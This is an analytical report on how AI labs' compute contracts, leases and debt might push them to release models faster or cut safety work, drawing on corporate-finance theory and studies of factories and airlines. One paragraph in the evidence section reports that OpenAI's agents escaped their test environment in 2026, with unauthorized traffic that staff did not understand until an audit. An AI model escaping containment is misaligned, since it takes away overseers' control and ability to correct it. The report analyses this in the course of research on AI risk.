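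The same dependence can be more dangerous for one supplier than another. Microsoft and Oracle have similar exposure to OpenAI, but only Oracle had its credit rating downgraded in July 2026 (Bawa, 2026, *Microsoft's OpenAI exposure matches Oracle's. Only Oracle got downgraded*). Microsoft's other businesses bring in far more cash than Oracle's, so it could survive the loss of OpenAI's payments much more easily.

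Smaller suppliers depend even more on a single customer. Cape Fear Advisors compared the average yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's current revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Nscale, a young neocloud, has signed a contract worth about 23 times its annual revenue per year, so its future depends almost entirely on building the contracted capacity and getting paid for it. The hyperscalers' percentages are low partly because they compare one contract with all of a company's sales, including unrelated ones such as advertising and groceries. The backlog figures are better for judging whether their new data centers will have customers.

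### Who has more bargaining power?

A long contract fixes the price for years, so bargaining power matters mainly when a lab needs more capacity, a contract ends, or one side can't do what it promised. Each side's power then depends on its alternatives.

Suppose a lab pays $10 billion a year for a data center. The supplier's next-best tenant would pay $6 billion, and the lab could get similar capacity elsewhere for $13 billion. If they had to renegotiate, any price between $6 billion and $13 billion would leave both better off than separating. In a shortage, other tenants might offer $12 billion and the lab might have to pay $18 billion elsewhere, so the supplier could demand more. In a slump, the supplier might have no other tenant, so the lab could ask for a large discount despite its contract.

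Compute is currently scarce, which favors suppliers. Anthropic can't easily move several billion dollars' worth of computing a month to other suppliers. Switching also takes engineering work, because software tuned for one kind of chip may run badly or not at all on another.

Anthropic's main suppliers also compete with it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop their own AI, and SpaceX sells the Grok models. Anthropic warns in its filing that cloud providers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete. The providers also buy Anthropic's models, so treating it badly would hurt them too.

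Anthropic has tried to reduce this dependence by using several suppliers. Forlini describes Anthropic's "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This makes it easier to respond if one supplier raises prices or delivers late, but the minimum payments limit how much business Anthropic can move. Anthropic Direct gives it more control over its data centers, though it will still depend on chip makers and on the partners who run the sites.

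OpenAI has also spread its business across more suppliers. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new compute, so OpenAI can buy elsewhere. In the same agreement, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, which commits it to Microsoft for years.

A very large customer gains bargaining power over its suppliers if it gets into financial trouble. If OpenAI could not pay Oracle in full, Oracle could enforce the contract and risk ending up with empty data centers, or it could accept lower payments. It would probably consider accepting less, because few companies could take over a $300 billion contract. OpenAI's other creditors might face the same choice, and each would prefer that the others accept less.

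SpaceX must pay rent for nearly five years on the new chips it leases from Apollo's affiliate, while Anthropic will soon be able to end its agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. SpaceX may use the chips for its own models or for other customers. But if it needs Anthropic's payments to help cover the rent, it has taken a risk similar to Anthropic's own, because it has long obligations to a supplier and short commitments from a customer.

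### What have competition authorities found?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied these relationships before the labs signed most of their current contracts. Its January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff used the agency's power to demand internal documents, so they saw terms that were not public.

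The staff found that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes, rights to some of the labs' revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to exclusive deals. The labs had to spend much of the cloud companies' investment on those companies' services. The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make it costlier for labs to switch providers, limit other developers' access to compute and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. They did not conclude that any partnership had broken the law, and two of the five commissioners dissented from part of the report.

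Anthropic's filing supports some of these concerns. The company's minimum payments make switching suppliers expensive, and it warns about what those suppliers might learn. Exclusivity seems less of a concern, because both labs now buy from several competing cloud companies. Smaller developers may still struggle to find capacity when two labs have reserved so much of it, but contract totals alone can't show whether the partnerships caused this or the two labs had more demand and money.

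The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because it thought Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. That decision concerned jurisdiction, so it didn't settle whether the partnership harmed competition. In July 2025, a separate UK inquiry into cloud services recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft, partly because customers find it hard to switch providers. The European Commission opened investigations that November into whether the two companies' cloud services should face the stricter duties of its Digital Markets Act. The cloud investigations concern the whole market, and stricter rules on switching would not by themselves release a lab from a minimum payment it had already promised.

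## Why might fixed compute bills change what a lab decides to do?

A bill that a lab must pay regardless of what it does should not, by itself, change the best date to release a model. Suppose a lab can release a model now and earn 30, with an expected loss of 12 from faults it hasn't found, or test for two more months and earn 25, with an expected loss of 3. Before the compute bill, releasing now is worth 18 and waiting is worth 22. A bill of 10 lowers these to 8 and 12, and a bill of 20 lowers them to −2 and 2, so waiting is better by 4 in every case.

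The size of a lab's commitments is therefore weak evidence that it will rush. A fixed bill gives a lab a reason to rush only if the bill would hurt the slower plan more than the faster one. That can happen if the lab might run out of cash while it waits, if new funding depends on early revenue, if a debt needs refinancing, or if the lab might default and leave others with part of the loss.

### When does the date of the bill matter?

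In the example, waiting is better only if the lab survives the wait. If it has 6 in cash and owes 10 before the later release date, it has to borrow 4. A lender who trusted the lab's forecast would lend the money, since the model will earn 25. But outsiders can't easily check the forecast, and if they won't lend, the lab has to release early or fail.

Anthropic is not in this position. Even with no revenue, its cash at the end of September would cover about 22 months of compute and lease payments at the coming year's rate, though it has other costs and the payments rise later. OpenAI is more exposed because it is losing a lot of money and depends on outside funding.

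Conditions attached to funding can also change whether a lab releases now or waits. Suppose an investor offers the lab money on terms worth 5 to it, but only if revenue reaches a target that the lab can't meet without releasing now. Releasing now is then worth 23, and waiting is still worth 22. Google's promise to buy more Anthropic shares has a revenue condition of this kind. Amazon's promise depends on computing capacity instead, so it gives Anthropic less reason to release sooner.

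Refinancing can create similar pressure, because a lab that must replace a loan in March would like to show strong sales in February. SPVs and developers owe most of the debt behind the labs' compute, so the labs don't have to refinance it. But the labs will need new leases for the next generation of chips, and one extra percentage point of interest on a $35 billion deal would add about $350 million to the cost in the first year.

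### Does prepaid compute encourage more use?

If a take-or-pay contract requires a lab to pay for at least 100 units of compute and the lab needs only 70, it can use the other 30 at almost no extra cost. It might cut prices, offer a larger free service or let its models work longer on each task, all of which favor wider deployment. It could also give the spare units to safety researchers, who could test models against more kinds of attack or check more of what the models do in use.

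A fixed compute bill makes safety research cheaper only if the chips would otherwise sit idle. Anthropic has been paying extra for short-term compute, which it probably wouldn't do if it had many unused chips. When compute is that scarce, a lab that gives chips to safety research can't use them for customers or training unless it rents replacements. Spare capacity is more likely in a slump, when the lab may have less money to pay researchers.

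Labs can't easily avoid this problem by signing smaller contracts. In December 2025, according to EconoTimes, Amodei said that too little capacity could send customers to competitors, while too much could leave Anthropic without enough revenue to pay for it.

### How can debt make a bad gamble attractive?

When a lab might default, its owners and creditors can want different things. Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained why nobody would lend $100 million to an entrepreneur who had invested only $10,000. The entrepreneur would have a strong incentive to choose projects with huge payoffs and little chance of success, because the entrepreneur would keep most of the gains while the creditors would bear most of the losses. Economists now call this problem risk-shifting.

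Suppose a lab owes 100. A careful plan is certain to make the lab worth 120. A fast plan has equal odds of making it worth 200 or nothing, so the lab would be worth 100 on average, 20 less than under the careful plan. But the owners get only what remains after the lab pays its creditors. They would get 20 from the careful plan and an average of 50 from the fast one, which leaves them 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. Choosing the fast plan therefore gains the owners 30 on average and loses the creditors 50.

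The amount the lab owes determines which plan its owners prefer:

| Lab owes | Owners' average under the careful plan | Owners' average under the fast plan | Owners prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | Careful |
| 40 | 80 | 80 | Neither |
| 70 | 50 | 65 | Fast |
| 100 | 20 | 50 | Fast |

*A hypothetical lab whose owners care only about the average result.*

The fast plan could lead to default in every row except the first, but the owners prefer it only when the lab owes more than 40. A small chance of default therefore makes owners reckless only if they also have fairly little to lose. Anthropic's owners have a lot to lose because their shares are so valuable. A collapse in the share price would strengthen their incentive to gamble, even if Anthropic signed no new contracts.

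The problem arises in Jensen and Meckling's model because the owner sells the debt first and chooses the project afterward. Lenders who anticipate that choice will adjust what they pay for the debt. Ignoring interest, they would pay 100 for the lab's promise to repay 100 if they trusted it to follow the careful plan, but only 50 if they expected the fast one. The owners would have 100 in cash and shares worth 20 in the first case, and 50 in cash and shares worth 50 in the second. They would bear the 20 of lost value themselves, so they would benefit from a believable promise to be careful.

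A reputation can make such a promise more believable, because a lab that wants to borrow next year has a reason not to harm this year's lenders. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have short credit histories, and Diamond's *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* showed that reputation may not at first restrain such borrowers when lenders have too much trouble telling good borrowers from bad ones.

Debt might also affect how labs compete. In *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, a paper about limited liability, Brander and Lewis argue that financial markets and product markets have important links. If a lab's owners would lose everything in a weak market, they may plan only for a strong one and expand quickly. Rivals would then have to decide whether to hold back or expand quickly too.

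Jensen and Meckling were concerned with losses to creditors, whereas the worst harm from a careless AI release might fall on people who have no contract with the lab. Even a lab without debt might give that harm too little weight. Debt can make this worse, because a lab near default has little left to pay in damages, so its owners have less to fear from a lawsuit.

### Why might a lab skip safety work that is worth its cost?

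*Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976) showed that debt can also discourage a company from making a good investment, a problem known as debt overhang.

Suppose a lab owes 100 and has even odds of a good year or a bad one. In the good year it will be worth well over 100. In the bad year it will be worth 60, or 85 if it has already spent 10 on safety work that limits the damage from an accident. The safety work adds 25 half the time, or 12.5 on average, which is more than it costs. But in the bad year the creditors take everything, so if the owners put up the 10, they lose all of it and the creditors gain 12.5 on average. If the lab owed only 50, the owners would receive the whole benefit and would pay for the work. They would not pay for it if the lab owed more than 65.

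In Myers's simplest case, a company owns nothing except an opportunity to invest. Without debt, it invests whenever the resulting asset is worth more than it costs. With debt, its shareholders invest only if the asset is worth more than its cost plus the debt payment, so they pass up some good investments. This happens only if the debt comes due after the company has to decide whether to invest. If it comes due before, the creditors are either repaid or take over the company and make the investment themselves. Anthropic's commitments stretch to 2045, so most of its payments will come due long after its next few decisions about safety.

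Besides factories, Myers counted maintenance, marketing, research, and recruiting and training employees as investments of this kind, because a company can choose to spend less on any of them. Safety research clearly qualifies for the same reason.

Myers also doubted that lenders could solve the problem with a contract. Usually only the managers can estimate what an investment is worth, and managers who don't want to make it can give a low estimate. Myers thought no sane lawyer would try to write a contract that banned "suboptimal decisions". Lenders could enforce a promise to invest if the company set the money aside in advance, but the company would then have to make the investment even if it turned out to be bad. The value of safety work is especially hard to estimate, so his doubts seem to apply more strongly to labs.

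The creditors could instead pay the 10 themselves and still gain 2.5 on average. A bank might do this if it were the only creditor, but a lab owes money to cloud providers, chip lessors and landlords, and each would prefer that someone else paid.

Debt overhang also limits how much a company can borrow. Beyond some point, a company that promises higher payments becomes so likely to pass up good investments that lenders will offer it less money. This may be one reason labs have needed guarantees from their suppliers.

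Companies whose value lies mostly in future opportunities have the most to lose from fixed bills. In *Real Options, Taxes and Financial Leverage*, Myers and Read (2020) calculated that the target debt ratio for such an opportunity is almost always negative, so a company should hold spare cash against it instead of borrowing. Much of a lab's value is in models it hasn't built yet. Anthropic's large cash holdings fit this theory, but its long leases don't. Myers and Read also thought rigorous tests on growth companies "seem nearly impossible", so the theory is not much of a guide to how labs behave.

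### Does debt reduce product quality?

A lab pays for testing before a release, but much of the benefit comes later, when customers learn whether they can rely on the model. Suppose testing costs 10 now and protects 15 of next year's profit. A financially secure lab would run the tests. If a lab had a 40% chance of failing before next year, its owners could expect a benefit of only 9 and might skip them.

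Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, found that debt can make it harder for a company to convince customers that it will maintain high quality. But debt can make this easier for a company whose assets would sell for a lot in liquidation. For example, the owners of such a company, if it had no debt, might cut quality for a quick profit, then close the company and keep the sale proceeds. Debt would send much of that money to creditors, so the owners would gain less from ruining the company's reputation.

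A lab that leases its chips can't sell them if it closes. Its models and software may be valuable, but a buyer might pay little for them if newer models are better. The harmful effect of debt therefore seems more relevant to labs than the helpful one, and off-balance-sheet financing may strengthen that harmful effect because it leaves the lab with fewer assets to sell.

The effect also depends on how much a reputation for safety is worth. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices help a lab recruit staff and sometimes win customers, which encourages other labs to copy them. He accepts that commercial competition can also have the opposite effect. If he is right, a lab that expects to survive has a commercial reason to be careful. That reason is stronger for faults that customers will notice, such as a coding agent that deletes files, than for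 a rare disaster that mostly hurts other people.

### Can fixed bills make a lab more careful?

Jensen later argued that debt can improve managers' decisions when a company has more cash than good projects, because it forces them to pay out money they may otherwise waste. By this argument, a lab with large bills might cancel an expensive training run that had poor prospects. It would also have a good reason to avoid an incident that could drive away the customers whose payments it needs.

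However, this argument fits labs less well than the companies Jensen had in mind. It is most convincing for a business that brings in more cash than it can usefully invest, and labs have been raising money to expand. Also, a loan repayment leaves managers with less money to invest, but a take-or-pay contract requires them to spend that money on compute, which commits a lab to building too much if that is its main temptation.

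A fixed bill can restrict caution as well as waste. If Anthropic's managers wanted to spend more on safety than its investors liked, the founders could use their voting majority to protect that spending, but the company would still have to pay its suppliers.

### Do leases and take-or-pay contracts work like debt?

Labs mostly owe rent and minimum payments for services, so these theories apply to them only if such contracts create the same incentives as loans. In *Stockholder, Manager, and Creditor Interests*, Jensen and Smith treat leases, like bonds, as fixed claims whose holders can come into conflict with shareholders. Labs also fit two of the theories' assumptions well. They sign their contracts before they make most decisions about testing and release, and their shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

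The main difference between a lab and an ordinary borrower is that the borrower has usually already spent the money, while the lab will receive more compute in return for its future payments. Suppose a lab must pay 100 for capacity that other companies would rent for 90. If it is allowed to sublet, its net burden is 10. If market rents rise to 120, the contract is worth 20 to the lab, and if they fall to 30, the burden is 70. A contract that commits a lab to billions in payments might therefore create almost no overhang when rents are rising, as they were in early 2026, but could create a serious one in a slump.

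Contracts also differ in how closely they resemble debt. Anthropic's five-year lease on chips is close to a loan because the rent must cover most or all of the chips' cost. Its agreements with SpaceX will be much less like debt once either side can leave on 90 days' notice. A take-or-pay contract with a cloud provider is somewhere in between. If the lab defaulted, the provider could resell the capacity, though perhaps at a much lower price.

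Some suppliers, such as Amazon and Google, also own shares in Anthropic. They would lose part of their expected payments if Anthropic failed, but their shares would gain value if a risky plan succeeded. This reduces the conflict between owners and creditors, and it may also give these suppliers less reason than an ordinary lender to demand caution. Broadcom's guarantee gives the lenders it protects less reason to watch what Anthropic does, and gives Broadcom more reason to do so.

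The basic versions of risk-shifting and debt overhang also assume that managers act for shareholders. An independent trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's board, so the company's managers might turn down a gamble that shareholders would like. They would have less freedom if the company were close to running out of cash.

### What would a 60-to-90-day wait cost?

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would make frontier labs wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei suggests a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version.

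Anthropic's $70.7 billion of compute and lease payments for the coming year would average about $194 million a day. The next table compares the payments due during waits of different lengths with Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

| Length of wait | Payments due | Revenue at the third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $2.7bn | $2.6bn |
| 60 days | $11.6bn | $11.1bn |
| 90 days | $17.4bn | $16.7bn |

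*The calculation spreads both totals evenly over the year. Actual payments will vary from month to month.*

The payments in the table are an upper limit on the compute spending a wait could waste, not an estimate of the wait's cost. Anthropic would waste all of it only if it earned nothing and left every chip idle, but it would keep earning money from its existing models. Amodei's proposal wouldn't by itself stop Anthropic from selling the new model either, since it restricts only the use of that model to improve later ones. Under the 14-day version, safety and security researchers can also keep using the new model, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

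Capability research could also continue. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers would still have the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. A 60-day wait might therefore delay the next model by much less than 60 days.

The main financial cost to Anthropic would be sales lost because the next model arrived later. If the wait delayed the model by 30 days and the model would have raised revenue by 20%, Anthropic would lose about $1.1 billion of sales at the third-quarter pace, less than a tenth of the $11.6 billion in the table. If the delay lasted the full 60 days and the model would have raised revenue by 50%, the loss would be about $5.6 billion. The compute bill does not cap this loss, which could be larger still if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

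In both cases, Anthropic would lose the same sales even if it had no fixed bills. The bills would matter if the loss left Anthropic unable to pay them or caused it to miss a condition for new funding. A loss of $1.1 billion is less than 1% of the cash Anthropic held in September. A lab with little cash and a funding round a month away might be unable to afford the same loss.

Competition could make a lab lose more by waiting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) presents the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended as a sign of investor pressure. This is plausible, but a lab with no debt and patient investors could also prefer a short wait if its rivals weren't waiting. Parekh notes that, by Amodei's account, the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that covered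 all of them would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting, but not the threat from labs abroad.

The delay would grow if the rule applied to one model after another. Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 126 days and a 14-day wait by about 37. Lifland, who works on that project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland wants a longer wait, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

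Delaying training has a different cost from limiting how a lab can use a finished model. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. About $8.1 billion of payments would fall due in that time. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay doesn't cover the rest of the company's research, and Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that its current models remain on sale. Anthropic could use some of the chips it had reserved for pretraining to serve customers or run safety tests. If those chips replaced some of its short-term compute, the delay would save it some money in the meantime.

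## Is there evidence that financing has made labs move faster or take less care?

Outside finance has let at least one lab order compute well before it could have paid for it. It is harder to show that fixed bills push labs to earn money sooner, because rivals and shareholders also push them to do so. No published study appears to test whether those bills made a lab cut its safety testing or release a model early. Most researchers who tested similar questions in factories and airlines found that companies become less safe under financial pressure.

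### Has outside money brought compute forward?

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, so the plan equaled more than five years of revenue at that rate. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout. That includes the loans for the TPU racks and for Fluidstack's five data centers, which lenders funded before construction began.

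Epoch AI's conclusion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute is based on only one lab, a successful one. A lab that lenders turned away would have no buildout to study. Lenders were also cautious about some of the projects. The debt for TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site pays 7.75% interest even with Google's support, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that investors saw meaningful risks.

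Anthropic's cash holdings give a rough idea of how much time the debt saved. By the end of September 2026, the company held more than twice the cash needed for the whole $50 billion program. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised. Much of the debt dates from early 2026, so waiting to pay cash might have delayed the start by less than a year. The delay could have been longer, because Anthropic needs that cash for other expenses too. Most of the cash came from investors, so without any outside money the wait would have been much longer.

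The debt has probably had little effect on Anthropic's models so far. Most of the racks had not arrived by the end of June, so they can't explain how quickly Anthropic released models in the first half of the year. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes similarly distinguishes capacity a lab has under contract from capacity that has power, permits and a working connection.

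Once the racks are running, labs may use much of the capacity to build new models. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve customers. Getting compute earlier therefore probably means getting new models earlier, but these figures don't show how much earlier. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) proposes the same chain from finance to infrastructure to capability as a framework for future research to test.

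### Do compute bills make labs chase revenue?

Anthropic warns investors that it "must grow" to pay for its commitments, which comes close to saying that financing influences its decisions. But companies write the risk sections of investor filings broadly, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning shows that Anthropic knows about the pressure to grow, but not that this pressure caused any particular decision.

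Anthropic's discounts for customers who sign multi-year contracts are better evidence. Compute is scarce, so a company that only wanted the most revenue this year would have little reason to discount it, while one with fixed bills has good reason to accept a lower price for income it can count on. But the discounts also make it harder for customers to leave for OpenAI. Rolfes thinks Anthropic has to become so embedded in its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible, which would be a sensible goal even if Anthropic owed nothing.

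OpenAI's move into advertising is similarly ambiguous evidence. In 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort". In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in a low-priced subscription. By then its compute contracts had grown enormously, and it was losing a lot of money. But OpenAI might have introduced ads anyway, since most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and Google and Meta built their businesses on advertising without comparable compute bills. OpenAI's revenue growth slowed later in 2026, which may have made the ads more important to it but can't explain why it introduced them.

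Shareholders also put pressure on labs. Rolfes estimates Anthropic's margin at 44% and thinks it must reach 70% to justify the company's share price. He advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could "slow product releases" or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. An investor who paid a high price for the shares would care about those effects even if Anthropic had bought all its chips with cash.

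Competition could also explain why labs hurry. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), labs race because they value early rewards more than late ones, would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, and want to beat their rivals. None of these reasons requires debt. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. It would have the same reason to hurry if its compute bills were canceled.

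Outsiders could more easily identify the effect of compute bills if a lab changed its prices or release dates soon after its payment schedule changed, while its rivals did nothing new. They can rarely make that comparison because labs publish few of their payment dates and rivals release models often.

### Has a lab cut safety work because of its bills?

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the money behind the labs "will not let the companies slow down". It cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed up to $517 billion of compute agreements in the eleven months to August 2026. The paper says that nobody can undo the part already built, and that investors have priced the rest on the same bet that the labs will move fast.

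The first part of this argument is weak, because money already spent doesn't by itself make a quick release more attractive. The second part is more plausible, because a lab that disappointed investors might have to pay more for its next round of funding. But Rosenbacke and colleagues don't test either part against what labs have done.

No public account of an AI lab names a decision, the compute bills that led to it and the harm that followed. Investigators had this stronger kind of evidence after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) reports that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

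Two AI researchers have made serious complaints about AI development, but neither blamed Anthropic's financial commitments in the statements that Rosenbacke and colleagues report. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the labs were racing toward self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and stayed, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

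Some of the pressure seems to have come before the largest contracts. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's long-term safety research, resigned in May 2024, more than a year before OpenAI signed its largest deals with Oracle and Microsoft. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and said that his team had struggled to get enough compute. More outside financing might have eased that shortage.

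The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in 2026 is also hard to connect to finance. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Overstretched staff could easily make that mistake, but well-funded staff facing a new kind of problem could make it too.

### When have labs chosen caution over money?

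Anthropic's decision to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is probably the best counterexample. It gave access only to selected organizations, through a program called Glasswing. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic extended the program in June to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. At the time, Anthropic expected that many other companies might have comparable models within six to 12 months, so by restricting access it gave up some of the sales it could have made during a short lead.

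Caution may not have been Anthropic's only reason for limiting the release. The company was short of compute and might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone. It could also still earn money from the organizations that had access. The decision shows that large bills don't always lead to the widest possible release, but it doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic was willing to lose.

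Anthropic gave up other business in a dispute with the US military. It rejected a condition that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later labeled the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the label in September, though Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The company warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). This restraint was about how customers use the models, so it is little evidence of how thoroughly Anthropic tests them.

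Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some room for such choices. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated public purpose, which Anthropic defines as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can cite this duty if investors object to a costly delay, but it doesn't specify how long a delay should be.

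In September 2026, the leaders of several labs publicly supported slower development. Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow its pace, and Sam Altman agreed. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Musk and Hassabis both work for companies that supply Anthropic with compute.

Labs can publicly support a slowdown without giving up much, and the first step that Anthropic and OpenAI committed to was permanent access for outside evaluators, not a slowdown. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. The leaders' preference for acting together suggests that they worry more about rivals than about compute bills, because an industry-wide slowdown would mainly remove the risk of falling behind, and Anthropic would still have to pay its bills. This isn't conclusive,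 because less competition might also let labs charge higher prices, which would help them pay.

Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it can draw on Alphabet's money. If labs were racing mainly to satisfy lenders, Hassabis should feel much less pressure than Altman. Yet the lab leaders said that none of them could slow down alone. The comparison is imperfect because Alphabet has large financial commitments of its own.

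### What have studies of other industries found?

Cohn and Wardlaw provide some of the best evidence that a company's finances affect safety. They matched US government records of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces, then looked at how injuries at each workplace changed as its owner's debt changed, allowing for industry and state trends.

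When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large increase, its injury rate the following year rose by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Injuries rose after debt increased but not before, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the debt.

Cohn and Wardlaw considered this evidence far from conclusive, partly because badly run companies might have both more debt and more accidents. They therefore studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in oil prices. For each event, they compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

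The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The effect was stronger at companies with more debt. A hidden difference between the companies could explain one of these results, but to explain them all it would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events.

The airline studies relate more directly to product safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's profit margin with its accidents the next year, controlling for differences such as how often and how far it flew. Less profitable airlines had higher accident rates, and the link was clearest at small and midsize carriers. The estimates are less certain because accidents were rare, at about 1.3 per airline per year, including nonfatal ones. That rarity may also explain why earlier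 studies with less data found little connection.

Cohn and Wardlaw cite a finding by Phillips and Sertsios (2013) that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. Passengers notice these problems quickly, which should give airlines a strong reason to avoid them, so a distressed company might neglect a rare danger even more readily. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite a study by Dionne and colleagues, which found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth. This fits the theory that owners take bigger risks when they have little left to lose.

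The evidence is mixed. Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of US workplace safety rules, but their sample was small, and Cohn and Wardlaw point out that a company can become more dangerous without breaking a rule. Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, carried out at BYU, is harder to reconcile with the simple theory. The university reports that airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that profits differed from the airline's goal, an accident was 7% less likely.

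Madsen's result suggests that managers may cut corners when a little more profit would let them reach a target. Similarly, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that workplace injuries were higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2017) found that injury rates fell after private-equity firms bought companies. Private-equity buyers usually add debt, so this is hard to explain if debt is always harmful. They thought injuries fell because owners no longer had to worry as much about short-term results. By this reasoning, Anthropic's November listing could put more pressure on safety than some of its leases do.

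Lenders can also make safety worse by taking more control. When a company breaks the conditions of a loan, its lenders can demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that lenders' pressure to cut costs at such companies harmed workplace safety. In AI, this seems most relevant to neoclouds, because they borrow directly. Their lenders could force cuts in maintenance or staffing, but would have little say over how a lab tests its models.

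### How much of this applies to AI labs?

Cohn and Wardlaw explain their result by arguing that spending on workplace safety pays off slowly, and that serious accidents are so infrequent that managers find it hard to show investors what the spending is worth. Testing an AI model for rare but severe failures has both problems.

A 5.6% increase in factory injuries can't be translated into an effect size for AI labs. Factories have many accidents, which researchers can count and compare, while a lab might skip tests for years without visible harm and then have one disaster. Few labs have long records of debt and cash flow, and only a handful are large enough to compare.

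The effect could be stronger at labs than at airlines. Rose noted that airlines must meet federal safety standards and that safer ones may pay less for insurance. AI labs face fewer detailed rules. According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers may therefore be unable to put much pressure on labs to be careful either.

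If these findings carry over to AI labs, they don't apply equally to every lab. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, and in Cohn and Wardlaw's experiments, more cash led to fewer injuries. OpenAI is losing money, which is closer to the conditions in which other companies became less safe. Smaller labs with little cash could be at even greater risk, as smaller airlines were in Rose's study.

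### Have lenders or suppliers lobbied against rules that could idle chips?

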